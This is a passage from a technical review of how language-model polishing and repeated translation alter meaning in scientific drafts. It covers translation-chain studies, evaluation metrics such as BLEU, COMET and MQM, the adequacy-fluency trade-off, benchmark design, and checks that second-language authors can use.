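Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, tested a much longer series of rewrites. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, translated 450 English passages into another language and back up to 100 times. The passages were 100 to 200 words long and came from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news stories.

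In one news story, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off the vehicle and wrote off a car worth £50,000. Llama repeatedly translated the story into Thai and back. After two round trips, the car was worth "up to" £50,000. After ten, a bus had been fined $50,000 because a large rock fell off it. After 100, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock, and there had been an explosion. The number 50,000 stayed the same throughout, but it changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to a compensation payment.

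To measure such changes, the researchers split each text into small factual statements and had another model check each one against the original. Thai did worst with both models on all three kinds of text. French, German and Dutch did best. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on less Thai, which would also explain why Mistral lost facts faster than Llama.

Routes through several languages gave even worse results. When each round trip went through French, Thai, Chinese and German before returning to English, only about 5% of the statements were still correct after ten round trips. Ten round trips on this route involve 50 separate translations, so the poor result reflects the number of steps as well as the languages. With only French and Thai, about 6% were still correct after ten round trips. After 100, the figure was 4% for both routes.

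The rephrasing test is closer to polishing, because the text stayed in English and the prompt told the models to preserve the full meaning. The models rephrased thirty news articles over 100 rounds. The wording quickly drifted from the original, while factual accuracy fell more steadily and had not clearly levelled off by the end. Llama alone did best, alternating between Llama and Mistral did worse, and adding Gemma as a third model did worse still.

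Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, was one of two changes in settings that reduced the damage in translation chains. When Llama translated between English and French at a temperature near zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two round trips and then held steady. At a temperature of 1, it kept falling. This makes sense because a model without randomness gives the same output for the same input, so once a text comes back unchanged, it will come back unchanged in every later round trip. However, most chat windows don't let users choose the temperature.

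Prompting the model with a strict instruction not to add, omit or modify any detail preserved more facts than a bare request to translate, but some facts were still lost.

The percentages are of little use to an author because these models are small by current standards, with seven to nine billion parameters, and authors don't polish a paper 100 times. The more useful findings are that randomness and loose instructions made the losses worse, and that each round started from the previous round's text, including its errors.

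### Four passes over the same translation

Tan and colleagues tested a more realistic number of passes with stronger models. Each model translated literary texts in seven language pairs and then improved its own translation up to four times. A judge model deducted points for each remaining error, with w = 1 for a minor error, 3 for a major one and 5 for a critical one:

Score = 100 − 1,000 · Σw / (length in tokens)

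One extra major error per 1,000 tokens therefore costs 3 points, and the score cannot fall below zero.

When DeepSeek-V3 polished its own translations with access to the original text, its fluency score rose by 2.6 points and its accuracy score barely changed (−0.2). Without the original, and with an instruction not to change the meaning, fluency rose by 2.0 points but accuracy fell by 3.8, which is about the same as adding a little more than one major error per 1,000 tokens. Polishing an author's draft is like working without the original, because the prompt doesn't contain what the author meant. But these were translations of fiction, and the drop may be smaller for a text that the author wrote directly in English.

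Repeated improvement did little harm when the models could see the original. Professional translators also assessed these versions and found that style and terminology improved for all four models they assessed, while accuracy fell slightly for three and rose for one. When they compared DeepSeek's initial translation directly with the version after four passes, however, they preferred the later version for accuracy in 50% of cases and the initial one in 16%.

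The researchers then looked at why fluency improved more reliably than accuracy. For a translation y of a source x, they computed two averages per token:

s(y) = log P(y) / |y|

s(y | x) = log P(y | x) / |y|

Here |y| is the length of the translation. The first value measures how probable the text is by itself under the model, and the second measures how probable it is as a translation of the source. When DeepSeek-V3 worked sentence by sentence, the first value rose by 0.041 after one pass and 0.057 after four, while the second fell by 0.151 after one pass and 0.175 after four. The text became more typical of the model's output but less closely tied to the source, and most of the shift happened in the first pass.

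The model was also no more likely to change words to which it had originally given a low probability than to change other words. Human editors usually look for weak spots, but the model's edits were spread over the whole text, so every pass puts good sentences at risk along with bad ones.

The model used for the last pass also mattered. DeepSeek-V3's translations scored 85.7, but their score fell to 75.9 after one pass by a much weaker Qwen model. An author who has polished a paper with a strong model could undo some of that work by running it through a free, weaker one before submission.

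### Polishing by section and by draft

Polishing a report section by section avoids the long inputs and outputs in which models tend to leave things out, and 600 words are easier to check against the draft than 5,000. But the model may then edit each sentence more heavily, and its input does not include its edits to the other sections. It might change the engineer's "plates" to "panels" throughout the methods section and to "specimens" throughout the results, leaving the report with two terms for the same thing.

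One compromise is to give the model the whole paper for reference and ask it to return only one section. Tan and colleagues got their most reliable improvements by showing the model the full text and having it edit about one sentence at a time. The distractor results from DELEGATE-52 are evidence against this approach because extra text made the losses worse, but the task didn't require those extra files. The rest of the paper being edited contains definitions and terms that the model needs.

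When an author has a model polish the whole text of each new draft, the older sentences risk a change of meaning every time. Suppose a paper grows by 40 sentences in each of five drafts, and each pass changes the meaning of one sentence in 200 on average. Polishing the whole text every time involves 40 + 80 + 120 + 160 + 200 = 600 sentence rewrites and causes three changes of meaning, while polishing only the new sentences involves 200 rewrites and causes one.

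The real difference may be smaller, because a repeated request tends to change less after the first pass. But writers seldom make the same request each time. They may ask for better grammar in one draft, a shorter text in the next, and then answers to the reviewers. In DELEGATE-52, mixed edits did far more damage than one repeated edit. The certainty of claims can also shift further over several paraphrases or review rounds.

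A second pass also has less evidence of what the writer meant. The engineer's "Eventually the effect comes from the zinc" contains a clue to the German "eventuell", which means "possibly". Once an earlier pass has changed the sentence to "an effect that ultimately stems from the zinc", that clue is gone. Even a better model, if given only the polished text, would have little evidence that the claim was meant as a possibility.

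## Measuring whether meaning was preserved

The experiments so far have measured lost meaning in many ways, from counting the numbers kept in a rewrite to having readers compare two sentences. Machine translation researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades, since a translation should also express the meaning of an existing text in good language. They distinguish adequacy (how fully and correctly an output conveys the source's meaning) from fluency (how natural and grammatical it is, judged without the source). Their tools are highly developed but unreliable for evaluating polished text, because polishing differs from translation.

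### Counting shared words

BLEU, a score from 2002, compares a translation with a reference, which is a person's translation of the same text. It counts runs of one to four neighbouring words. If pₙ is the share of the output's n-word runs that also occur in the reference, then

BLEU = B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^¼

B is a penalty for short outputs. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the output in words.

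A polished text usually has no reference text to compare it with, so the obvious substitute is the author's draft. The table shows BLEU scores for two rewrites of "The coating may reduce corrosion in sea water", ignoring capitals and punctuation.

| | "The coating reduces corrosion in sea water" | "In seawater, the coating possibly lowers corrosion" |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the meaning | No | Yes |
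| Matching words | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Matching two-word runs | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Matching three-word runs | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Matching four-word runs | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| BLEU | 0.42 | 0 |

BLEU can give a far higher score to a rewrite that turns a possibility into a fact than to one that keeps the possibility, if the first copies more of the wording. The metric works better over a whole test set than on one sentence, but a larger sample doesn't remove the advantage of copied wording.

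Another score, chrF, compares runs of up to six characters. Its usual setting ignores spaces, so "seawater" matches "sea water". But "reduces" also matches "reduce" almost completely, and the unfaithful rewrite still scores higher. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) points out a related weakness of word overlap in translation. When the references are all in a single style, different but equally accurate wording gets no credit.

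### Scores from embeddings and human ratings

BERTScore gives credit for similar words as well as identical ones. A language model turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the word's context. The similarity of two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|)

For each word xᵢ in the reference, BERTScore finds the most similar word yⱼ in the output, then averages over the n words of the reference:

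R = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Swapping the two texts gives a second average, P, and the final score is 2PR/(P + R). "Lowers" now gets credit for its similarity to "reduce". But when a rewrite drops "may", the other seven words of the draft still have close matches, and "may" gets partial credit for its similarity to the closest word in the rewrite.

COMET and MetricX are models trained to predict human ratings of translations. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes both. COMET-22 takes embeddings of the source, the translation and the reference as input. Its training data included ratings from the 2017 to 2019 editions of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. MetricX-25 is a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model that Google retrained on ratings from 2015 to 2023.

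Some scores don't need a reference translation. CometKiwi compares a translation directly with its source, and a general chat model can do the same if the prompt contains both texts and a rating scale. These scores seem better suited to polishing, where the draft can take the place of the source.

### Marking errors by hand

Researchers judge all these scores by how well they agree with people, who often work under a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). An annotator highlights each error in a translation and gives it a category, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style, and a severity. The usual penalty is

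MQM penalty = 5 · (major errors) + 1 · (minor errors)

so a lower figure is better. The task description from WMT (2026) defines a minor error as an imperfection that leaves the core message intact and a major error as one that confuses or misrepresents the meaning. It sets slightly different weights, deducting 10 points from 100 for a major error and 2.5 for a minor one. Systems have to report omissions in a separate field, because a missing word leaves nothing in the translation to highlight. A deleted "may" is an error of this kind.

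Under MQM, the polished coating report would get 15 penalty points for meaning, five each for "reduces", "ultimately" and "controlled". But to mark all three, an annotator would need to know what the engineer meant. One who saw only the English draft would probably mark just "reduces", for a total of five points.

Human annotators also miss many errors, even in translation. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin et al., 2025) had 13 professional linguists check English–Russian translations without time pressure. They spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each passage and marked 4.66 errors, while WMT's 2024 annotators spent 34 seconds and marked 0.65. A third group used WMT's simpler protocol, which records no error categories, but had to meet stricter language requirements than WMT's annotators. This group marked 3.34 errors per passage, so the choice of annotators and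 the time they take seem to matter at least as much as the protocol.

### How well the scores agree with people

Each year, WMT tests how well automatic scores agree with human ratings, both when they rank whole translation systems and when they rank translations of a single passage. For systems, it uses soft pairwise accuracy. A statistical test expresses how strongly the human ratings favour one system of a pair, as a value p_h between 0 and 1, and does the same for the automatic score, as p_m. The measure is the average over all pairs of

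1 − |p_h − p_m|

An automatic score therefore loses points both for choosing the wrong system and for being too sure or too unsure about the right one.

The 2025 figures below come from Lavie and colleagues and cover 14 language pairs. The 2026 figures cover eight pairs and are WMT's own results, as reproduced in *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026). The two passage columns use different measures, so figures can be compared only within a column.

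| Score | Systems, 2025 | Passages, 2025 | Systems, 2026 | Passages, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.553 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.530 | – | – |
| CometKiwi-22 (no reference) | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.724 | 0.426 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge (no reference) | 0.849 | 0.489 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge (no reference) | – | – | 0.924 | 0.736 |
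| Control that sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 | – | – |

In 2025, chat models were best at ranking systems but judged single passages less accurately than chrF, which only compares characters. Lavie and colleagues had not expected this and could not fully explain it. They mention that the texts were deliberately difficult, longer than in earlier years, and in a wider range of languages. By 2026, chat models led on both measures, even without a reference.

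The control in the last row has no access to the source or the reference, so it cannot compare meanings. Yet on single passages its scores matched human judgments about as well as GPT-4.1's did, and better than CometKiwi's. Translations with the wrong meaning probably often read badly too, so a metric can do fairly well by scoring the English alone. This would fail on a polished report, where the errors are in fluent sentences. In the 2025 tests with specially designed examples, evaluation systems still had trouble with text that was fluent but irrelevant to the source.

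### The trade-off between adequacy and fluency

A single score for adequacy and fluency might be harmless if the two always improved together. Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, proved that they cannot do so indefinitely. They define a translation system's accuracy as the average closeness of its output to the source or a reference, on whichever metric one chooses. A system is perfectly natural if nobody could distinguish its output, taken as a whole, from text that people originally wrote in the target language. Let A(N) be the best accuracy any system can reach while being at least as natural as N:

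A(N) = max accuracy(Q), over all systems Q with naturalness(Q) ≥ N

The proof shows that the accuracy limit A(N) never rises as naturalness N rises. Under a mild condition on the measure of naturalness, each equal gain in naturalness also lowers the limit by at least as much as the one before. A system well below the limit can still improve in both respects, so the conflict was easy to overlook when machine translation was poor.

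One example is the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett", in which the teacher is a woman. The translation "My teacher is nice" is natural English but loses that information, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps it but sounds odd.

The argument that accuracy and naturalness conflict depends on the assumption that the standard for natural English must not depend on the source language. Without that assumption, one could define the output of a perfectly accurate system as natural. The theory also applies to a system's output as a whole, and many individual sentences are both accurate and fluent.

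Polishing could involve a similar trade-off, because an author's meaning may require an unusual sentence. When Tan and colleagues had a model repeatedly polish its own translations, the text drifted from its source, as one would expect from such a trade-off.

Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, measured how often adequacy and fluency conflict. They split the human MQM annotations from five WMT datasets into adequacy errors and fluency errors, and ranked the translation systems on each. The two rankings ordered 26% to 33% of the pairs of systems differently, depending on the dataset. For each of those pairs, a single score has to contradict one of the rankings.

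The combined human score mostly followed adequacy, agreeing with it on 96% of pairs on average and with fluency on 76%. This is partly because the systems differed more in adequacy, where the variance between them was 0.36, compared with 0.12 for fluency. Whichever quality varies more has more influence on the total. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, express this as

β = σ_a² / (σ_a² + σ_f²)

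where σ_a² and σ_f² are the variances of the systems' adequacy and fluency scores. With the averages above, β is 0.75. Shayegh and Kazemi give some systems more weight than others until β reaches a value that the researcher has chosen, while keeping the weights as equal as possible.

The balance could easily be reversed in polishing. If several editing tools preserve meaning about equally well but differ greatly in style, β will be low. A score that researchers chose for its agreement with the combined human ratings would then mostly measure style.

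A total error score can favor the less accurate rewrite. In an invented example, Tool A removes every awkward phrase from a report but turns two tentative findings into facts, for a penalty of 2 × 5 = 10 points under MQM. Tool B preserves every claim but leaves 12 awkward phrases, for a penalty of 12 points. Tool A gets the better score, although only its version misleads the reader.

Popov and colleagues had linguists rate accuracy and fluency separately. The average of the two scores was almost identical for the human translation and for the best machine system (83.9 out of 100), but it hid differences between them. From more detailed results, the researchers conclude that the best systems may have overtaken human translators in accuracy while still lagging in fluency.

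Separate ratings of adequacy and fluency need not be less reliable than a single rating. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from the company Cohere, tested judges against human annotations of 24,000 passages in ten languages. Ratings from a chat model that rated adequacy and fluency separately and then averaged them agreed with the human annotations slightly better than ratings from one that gave a single rating.

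### Why these tools transfer poorly to polishing

When the draft is the reference, a model that copies it gets a perfect BLEU, chrF and BERTScore. If the model corrects "controlled" to "inspected", all three scores fall, even though the sentence now has the meaning the engineer intended. In translation, by contrast, a system that copies its source gets a low score because the output is in the wrong language.

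A professional editor's version could replace the draft as the reference, as in research on grammatical error correction. But the editor's wording is only one of many good versions, and an editor who doesn't consult the author may have misunderstood the draft. WMT (2026) obtained its latest references by correcting machine translations or by generating and selecting them automatically. A polishing benchmark that made its references in these ways could retain a model's misreadings wherever they sound plausible.

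Another problem with scores trained on human ratings is that the ratings were of translations. In *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy*, Deviyani and Diaz (2025) cite research in which such scores became much less reliable in unfamiliar subject areas. In their own tests, they also found significant differences in reliability between translation systems. A score that works well on German translations of news stories may therefore work badly on a language model's rewrite of a materials engineer's English, and researchers would have to test it on such rewrites first.

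### Embeddings, negation and hedges

Many rewriting studies, including the one by Abdulhai and colleagues, compare embeddings of whole sentences or documents. These comparisons detect changes of topic well, but a sentence and its negation have nearly the same topic. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives the example of "I go to school" and "I do not go to school", which get highly similar embeddings despite their opposite meanings. This happens because the models learn a word's meaning from the words around it, and affirmative and negative sentences share most of their context.

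The paper describes hedging as even less studied than negation. It retrains an embedding model on sets of sentences that differ in negation or certainty, so that "X is real" and "X may be real" get less similar embeddings. A study that uses an embedding model without this retraining cannot treat a high similarity score as evidence that a rewrite kept a "may".

General similarity scores also perform poorly on whole documents. The ones that Laban and colleagues tried, including a GPT-5.4 judge, accounted for at most 25% of the variation in the scores from their specialised programs, a correlation of at most 0.5.

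### Entailment in both directions

A text entails a statement if someone who accepts the text must also accept the statement. Language models can judge this for a pair of sentences, and testing both directions indicates what kind of change has occurred. These examples are invented:

| Draft | Rewrite | Draft entails rewrite | Rewrite entails draft | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The coating may reduce corrosion." | "The coating reduces corrosion." | No | Yes | Stronger claim |
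| "We tested 12 steel plates." | "We tested steel plates." | Yes | No | Lost detail |
| "The zinc did not slow corrosion." | "The zinc slowed corrosion." | No | No | Reversed claim |
| "We looked at the plates every week." | "We looked at the plates weekly." | Yes | Yes | None |

Checking only whether the rewrite entails the draft would miss the stronger claim in the first row. Even the two-way test depends on how the judge reads "may". A logician would say that something that does happen also may happen, but many readers take "may" to express doubt and would answer "no" in both columns.

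Evidence on the reliability of entailment-based measures is limited and mixed. Deviyani and Diaz cite a 2023 study by Chen and Eger that tested scores on texts altered to produce wrong results. Entailment-based scores were more robust than embedding-based ones for summaries, but not for translations. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026), a study of what sentence embeddings capture, used an entailment model to decide which statements belonged to a sentence. The model's remaining false positives were mostly statements that were true in the wider context. If a test of polishing had the same weakness, it could accept a sentence to which the language model had added a fact from elsewhere in the paper.

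That study had only 22 sentences with negation and 22 with modal verbs such as "may", too few for a precise estimate. If a test handled 18 of 22 correctly, for example, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 93%.

### Questions answered from both texts

In a question-based test, a model writes questions about either the draft or the rewrite, answers them from both texts and compares the answers. For the coating report, the answer to "How many plates did the team test?" is "12" in both. The answer to "Does the coating reduce corrosion?" is "possibly" in the draft but "yes" in the rewrite, so the test detects the missing hedge.

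But the result depends on the questions. "What does the coating reduce?" has the answer "corrosion" in both texts, so it doesn't reveal the change in the hedge. The questions also need to come from both texts, because questions based only on the draft can reveal a missing citation but are unlikely to reveal an invented limitation.

Question-answering checks are especially weak on ambiguous sentences. The answer to "Where does the effect come from?" is "the zinc" whether the author meant that the effect "possibly" or "ultimately" comes from it. In the experiment by Su and Cardie, models answered nearly all ambiguous questions without asking for clarification. A model that answers questions about an unclear draft may therefore choose the same reading as the model that polished it, and the answers would then match even if that reading was wrong.

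None of the rewriting experiments discussed so far used this method, so they provide no error rate for it. It seems best suited to facts with short answers, such as numbers, names, units and agents, and less suited to emphasis and the order of an argument.

### Comparing texts claim by claim

A claim-based test splits each text into short statements and checks whether the other text supports them. Mohamed and colleagues used such a test for their translation chains, and Liao and colleagues tracked individual claims through revisions. The results can form two percentages, one for lost content and one for added content:

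Preserved = draft claims that the rewrite supports / all draft claims

Supported = rewrite claims that the draft supports / all rewrite claims

The coating report contains four claims: the test on 12 plates, the effect on corrosion, the role of the zinc and the weekly checks. If the judge accepts that "reduces" implies "may reduce", the polished version supports all four of the draft's claims, so the preserved share is 100%. The draft supports three of the four polished claims, all except "reduces", so the supported share is 75%. But only the polished claim about the test on 12 plates matches what the engineer meant.

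Unlike a single score, this method shows which claim changed. However, researchers must decide what counts as a claim, and *Verifiable but Not Predictable* acknowledges that the number of propositions in a sentence depends on who counts them. Suppose a rewrite turns "We changed the sea water. The corrosion slowed" into "Changing the sea water slowed the corrosion". Researchers who list only the two events as claims would find both supported. To detect the error, they must also list the causal link as a claim.

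Judges also disagree about whether a claim has changed and by how much. Both the classifiers that Liao and colleagues used and the human readers in the study by Wu and colleagues disagreed about this.

### Chat models as judges

A chat model can carry out any of these tests, or rate how well a rewrite preserves the meaning. In the 2026 results for translation, chat models were the strongest automatic option. They also seem to do better when they compare candidates. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026), models that judged translations in pairs agreed with human ratings far better than scores given to each translation separately. The test covered about 400 paragraphs in two language directions.

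Model judges are more consistent than people. Tencent Hunyuan Team's judge identifies each error, its type and its severity before it gives a score out of 100. In ten runs on the same 651 translations, its scores for a translation had an average standard deviation of 3.3 points. Among ten human annotators with degrees in English, the figure was 15.6. But consistent scores can still be wrong, because a model can repeat the same mistake in every run. Measured against experts' revised scores, the judge chose the better of two translations in 59.9% of cases, compared with 54.7% for the average annotator.

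These percentages show that the task is hard for people as well as models. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that, on some tasks, models agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. But it describes the levels of agreement as low, so matching human performance is a modest achievement.

Asking a judge a narrow question may work better than asking a general one. The judge used by Belem and colleagues only compared how certain two texts sounded, and it caught most deliberate changes in certainty. But such a judge would miss a changed number or citation.

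### Translation back into the author's language

A model can also translate the polished text into the author's first language. The author can then read it in their strongest language and compare it with what they meant rather than with the wording of the draft.

The table sets this beside a flawless comparison of the two English texts. The German translations are plausible examples, not the output of a particular system.

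| Edit | Matches what the engineer meant | Comparison with the English draft | Translation back into German |
|---|---|---|---|
| "may reduce" becomes "reduces" | No | Detects the error | Detects it, because "verringert" expresses no doubt |
| "Eventually" becomes "ultimately" | No | Misses the error | Detects it, because "letztlich" is not "eventuell" |
| "controlled" stays | No | Misses the error | Misses it, because "kontrollierten" looks right |
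| "controlled" becomes "inspected" | Yes | Reports a false error | Accepts it, because "überprüften" has the right meaning |

Back-translation succeeds in three of these four cases, and comparison with the draft succeeds in one. But the case where back-translation fails is serious for second-language writers. English "controlled" can become German "kontrollierten", the word that misled the engineer in the first place. When a false friend is translated back this way, the German text is right even though the English text is still wrong.

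The translation can also introduce its own errors. Tencent's previous translation model made at least one accuracy error in 56% of 5,000 real-world samples, by the team's own automatic count. Its successor reduced the share of samples with mistranslations by 43%. The risk also depends on the language, and was highest for Thai in the translation chains that Mohamed and colleagues tested.

Some differences are harmless. If "Meine Lehrerin" becomes "my teacher" in English and then "mein Lehrer" when translated back, a German reader will notice that the teacher is now a man, although the English was acceptable. An automatic comparison of the two German texts would count this as an error, but the author can judge whether it matters.

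### Testing a measure with planted errors

Researchers can find out what a measure misses by damaging a text on purpose. Deviyani and Diaz took translations and made a worse copy of each, for example by removing a word or swapping two. The accuracy of a score is then the share of pairs in which it rates the original above the damaged copy:

Accuracy = (pairs with score(original) > score(damaged)) / (all pairs)

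Researchers can test a measure without human ratings if they already know which of two versions is worse. Deviyani and Diaz found that scores were least accurate on translations that were poor to begin with. If the same holds for polishing, a measure may be least reliable for the drafts that need the most editing.

Randomly damaging sentences is a weak way to test a measure of meaning, because removing a word often produces bad grammar, which can lower the score without any comparison of meanings. A stricter test would use errors that leave the sentence fluent. For the coating report, researchers could change "12 plates" to "21 plates", "may reduce" to "reduces", or "slowed" to "did not slow". They should also include faithful rewrites with very different wording, to check that these score well. BLEU would fail on the pair of sentences about sea water, because it gives the unfaithful version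 the higher score.

### What a sound benchmark would need

A benchmark for polishing should start with unedited technical drafts by second-language writers, labelled with each writer's first language and field. The writers would explain in their own language what each important claim means, how certain they are of it and what evidence supports it. They would do this before seeing any rewrite, because a fluent rewrite could change their memory of what they meant. For the zinc sentence, the engineer might write, "The zinc may be the cause, but we have not tested this." An annotator could then reject "ultimately" and accept "possibly". Writers should also be able to record that they had not decided between two meanings, or that either would do.

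Several current models would then edit the drafts, with separate requests for correction and polishing. Professional editors would edit the same drafts and could send queries to the writers. The comparison should also include the unedited drafts, to show which errors of meaning were already there. Repairing "controlled" would then count in a model's favor, and any errors the model introduced would be counted separately.

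Bilingual specialists with enough time would mark the errors, and the documents' writers would settle doubtful cases. Adequacy and fluency need separate scores, and each error needs a category, such as a lost hedge, a changed number, a wrong term, a missing citation or an added cause. According to *In the Blind* (2026), annotators marked 561,481 errors in WMT's 2026 data but assigned no categories, so nobody can look up how many involved a number or a negation.

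Before relying on an automatic measure, researchers would have to check that it detects planted errors, using hundreds of examples each for negation, numbers and modal verbs. They also need to report the detection rate for severe errors separately, as *Beyond Prompts* (2026) does for translation. Otherwise a measure could score well by finding many awkward phrases while missing the few reversed claims.

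The benchmark must also be large, because serious errors may be rare. If polishing changes the meaning of one sentence in 200, researchers would need about 4,800 sentences to estimate that rate to within 0.2 percentage points, and more if errors cluster in certain documents. They would learn little about such errors from an average quality score. The share of documents with at least one serious change of meaning would be more useful.

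A new WMT task in 2026 comes close to what a writer needs, because systems have to identify passages that contain no errors. It scores them with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which gives zero to a system that approves every passage, even if 99% of the passages are correct. For polishing, an error-free passage would be one in which the author found nothing to change after comparing it with their earlier statement of intent.

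## How writers can detect and limit changes of meaning

Only authors know what they meant, so they have to make the final check of a rewrite, which is harder in a second language. The engineer who tested the coating would notice at once if a German sentence turned a guess into a fact, but may not notice the difference between "eventually" and "ultimately" in English. Some remedies reduce the number of changes that need checking, and others let writers check them without relying on their intuition for English.

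### How well second-language writers judge edits

In autumn 2023, six researchers in health professions education tried ChatGPT as a language editor for their own papers. Their first languages included Sinhala, Dutch, German, Indonesian and French. Lingard, Chandritilake and colleagues (2023) describe the project in *Will ChatGPT's Free Language Editing Service Level the Playing Field in Science Communication?* The six submitted 17 paragraphs from their introductions and discussions to the free version, ChatGPT-3.5, which listed 127 edits.

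All six wrote that authors must look critically at such edits, and all six found this difficult. One author could not tell whether "moreover" and "furthermore" differ in use, but she objected to another edit because "system" and "framework" mean different things in her research. Her experience is only one case, but it suggests that experts can defend their technical terms more easily than their connectives. Another author accepted only two of nine changes.

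Lingard, a writing scholar, reviewed the edits separately. About half the edits in a typical paragraph replaced a word with a synonym without improving the text. Some made the wording more assertive, such as changing "growing" to "increasingly prevalent". ChatGPT-3.5 is now outdated, but the authors had difficulty judging English, and a better model doesn't remove that difficulty.

In a larger study, *How Non-native English Speakers Use, Assess, and Select AI-Generated Paraphrases* (Kim, Le and colleagues, 2024), 22 Korean university students wrote an email in English with a tool based on GPT-3. The tool offered four paraphrases of any text a student selected, with aids such as a quality score, a Korean translation and an explanation of the tone. The students replaced their own text with an unaltered suggestion 62% of the time. When they were still unsure, they often trusted the aids over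 their own judgement. One explained that "AI probably has a better understanding of English than I do".

That trust was partly misplaced, because the quality score measured both how well a paraphrase kept the meaning and how much its wording differed from the original. Six students used the score to break ties, and one took it to reflect "correctness". That student also kept accepting suggestions and rephrasing them because this raised the score, from 78 to 90 in one case.

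Students also accepted some wording that was more specific than their drafts. One student's "mistake" became a "miscalculation", and another's "I did not apply for the dorm" became "I missed the deadline". Both new versions may have been true in the scenarios the students were given. Kim and colleagues did not check whether the meaning had changed.

Writers with weaker English seem to need the most help. *Towards Explainable AI Writing Assistants for Non-native English Speakers* (2023) reports that these writers had more trouble choosing between paraphrases, while a participant who wrote about eight emails a day and read many by native speakers had no such trouble. The paper appears to draw on interviews that Kim and colleagues also used.

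None of these studies measured how many changes of meaning the writers missed. To find out, researchers would have to plant such changes in writers' own papers and count how many they caught.

### A request that lists the allowed edits

The simplest remedy is to tell the model which changes it may make. For example:

> Correct only spelling, articles, verb forms and punctuation. Do not replace a correct word, remove a "may", merge sentences or change their order. If a sentence has no error, copy it exactly.

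Requests of this kind reduce overcorrection in learners' essays, but a longer list of instructions is not always better. Karpo and Chernodub added 25 types of permitted correction to a prompt that already demanded minimal edits and contained eight worked examples. The addition improved the results of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1-Pro but worsened those of the other four commercial models, including GPT-5.4. When the researchers tuned the prompt for Gemini, they settled on a plain list of what to fix and what to leave alone, plus five examples, one of which needed no correction.

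A prompt that works well with one model can also fail with another. The small Qwen3-8B model made 7% of the necessary corrections with the prompt tuned for Gemini and 34% with a prompt tuned for Qwen. Writers can check for this problem by trying a borrowed prompt on a page with known errors before using it on a paper.

Language models can change wording even when explicitly told not to. Lingard and colleagues told ChatGPT not to change a word unless it could explain precisely why its own was better. It still changed "however" to "nevertheless", then described the choice as a matter of style. The newer models that Abdulhai and colleagues tested also altered arguments when asked only to correct grammar. Instructing a model to preserve certainty helps, but many shifts remain.

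A strict request also makes a model miss more real errors, and it does little for clumsy but grammatical sentences. An author can correct the whole paper first, then request fluency edits only for the sentences that still sound wrong, which leaves far fewer reworded sentences to check.

### Larger batches for minimal correction

An easy addition to a strict request is to send the sentences in batches. The writer can number them, send perhaps 15 at a time (about half an A4 page) and ask for a numbered list back. In tests by Karpo and Chernodub, larger batches made the models leave more sentences unchanged. For the three strongest models, the balance of precision and recall was slightly better at 15 sentences than at other batch sizes.

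Bigger batches kept raising precision, but the models missed more errors and the text became less fluent. Qwen3-8B left 81% of sentences unchanged when it received 120 at once, compared with 44% when it received them one at a time. Models may also omit content when given a whole paper, as with other long inputs, so there is little reason to submit much more than a page at a time.

Requiring the model to return each sentence under its own number also gives it less opportunity to merge "We changed the sea water" with "The corrosion slowed" and invent a causal link. The experiment did not test this. It used unrelated sentences from learners' essays, and results may differ for consecutive sentences in a paper.

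### Keeping only the edits that several outputs share

A model that edits the same text several times will usually make somewhat different changes. Goto and colleagues use this to filter out unnecessary ones. Their program extracts the set of edits Eᵢ from each of k outputs and counts how often each edit e occurs:

count(e) = Σᵢ δ(e, Eᵢ)

Here δ is 1 if output i contains the edit and 0 if it doesn't. The program applies an edit to the draft only if its count reaches a threshold τ.

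Suppose the engineer writes "The coating may reduces corrosion in sea water", and a model returns three versions (all invented):

1. "The coating may reduce corrosion in sea water."
2. "The coating reduces corrosion in seawater."
3. "The coating may reduce corrosion in seawater."

| Edit | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reduces" becomes "reduce" | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
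| Delete "may" | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| "sea water" becomes "seawater" | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |

A threshold of two votes produces "The coating may reduce corrosion in seawater", which keeps the hedge "may" but includes one unnecessary, harmless edit. With a threshold of three, no edit passes and the grammatical error stays. With a threshold of one, all three edits pass and produce "The coating reduce corrosion in seawater", which contains an error that was in none of the versions. Requiring more than half the votes prevents this, because two edits that never occur together can't both have a majority.

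Goto and colleagues used eight outputs and chose the threshold separately for each model and dataset, between six and eight votes for the results below. The table compares a single output with the result of the vote, in per cent. CWEB-G contains far fewer errors than the learners' essays in BEA-2019, so it is more like a careful draft.

| Model | BEA-2019 precision | BEA-2019 recall | CWEB-G precision | CWEB-G recall |
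|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.4 → 65.0 | 64.4 → 60.3 | 29.4 → 40.8 | 63.9 → 52.1 |
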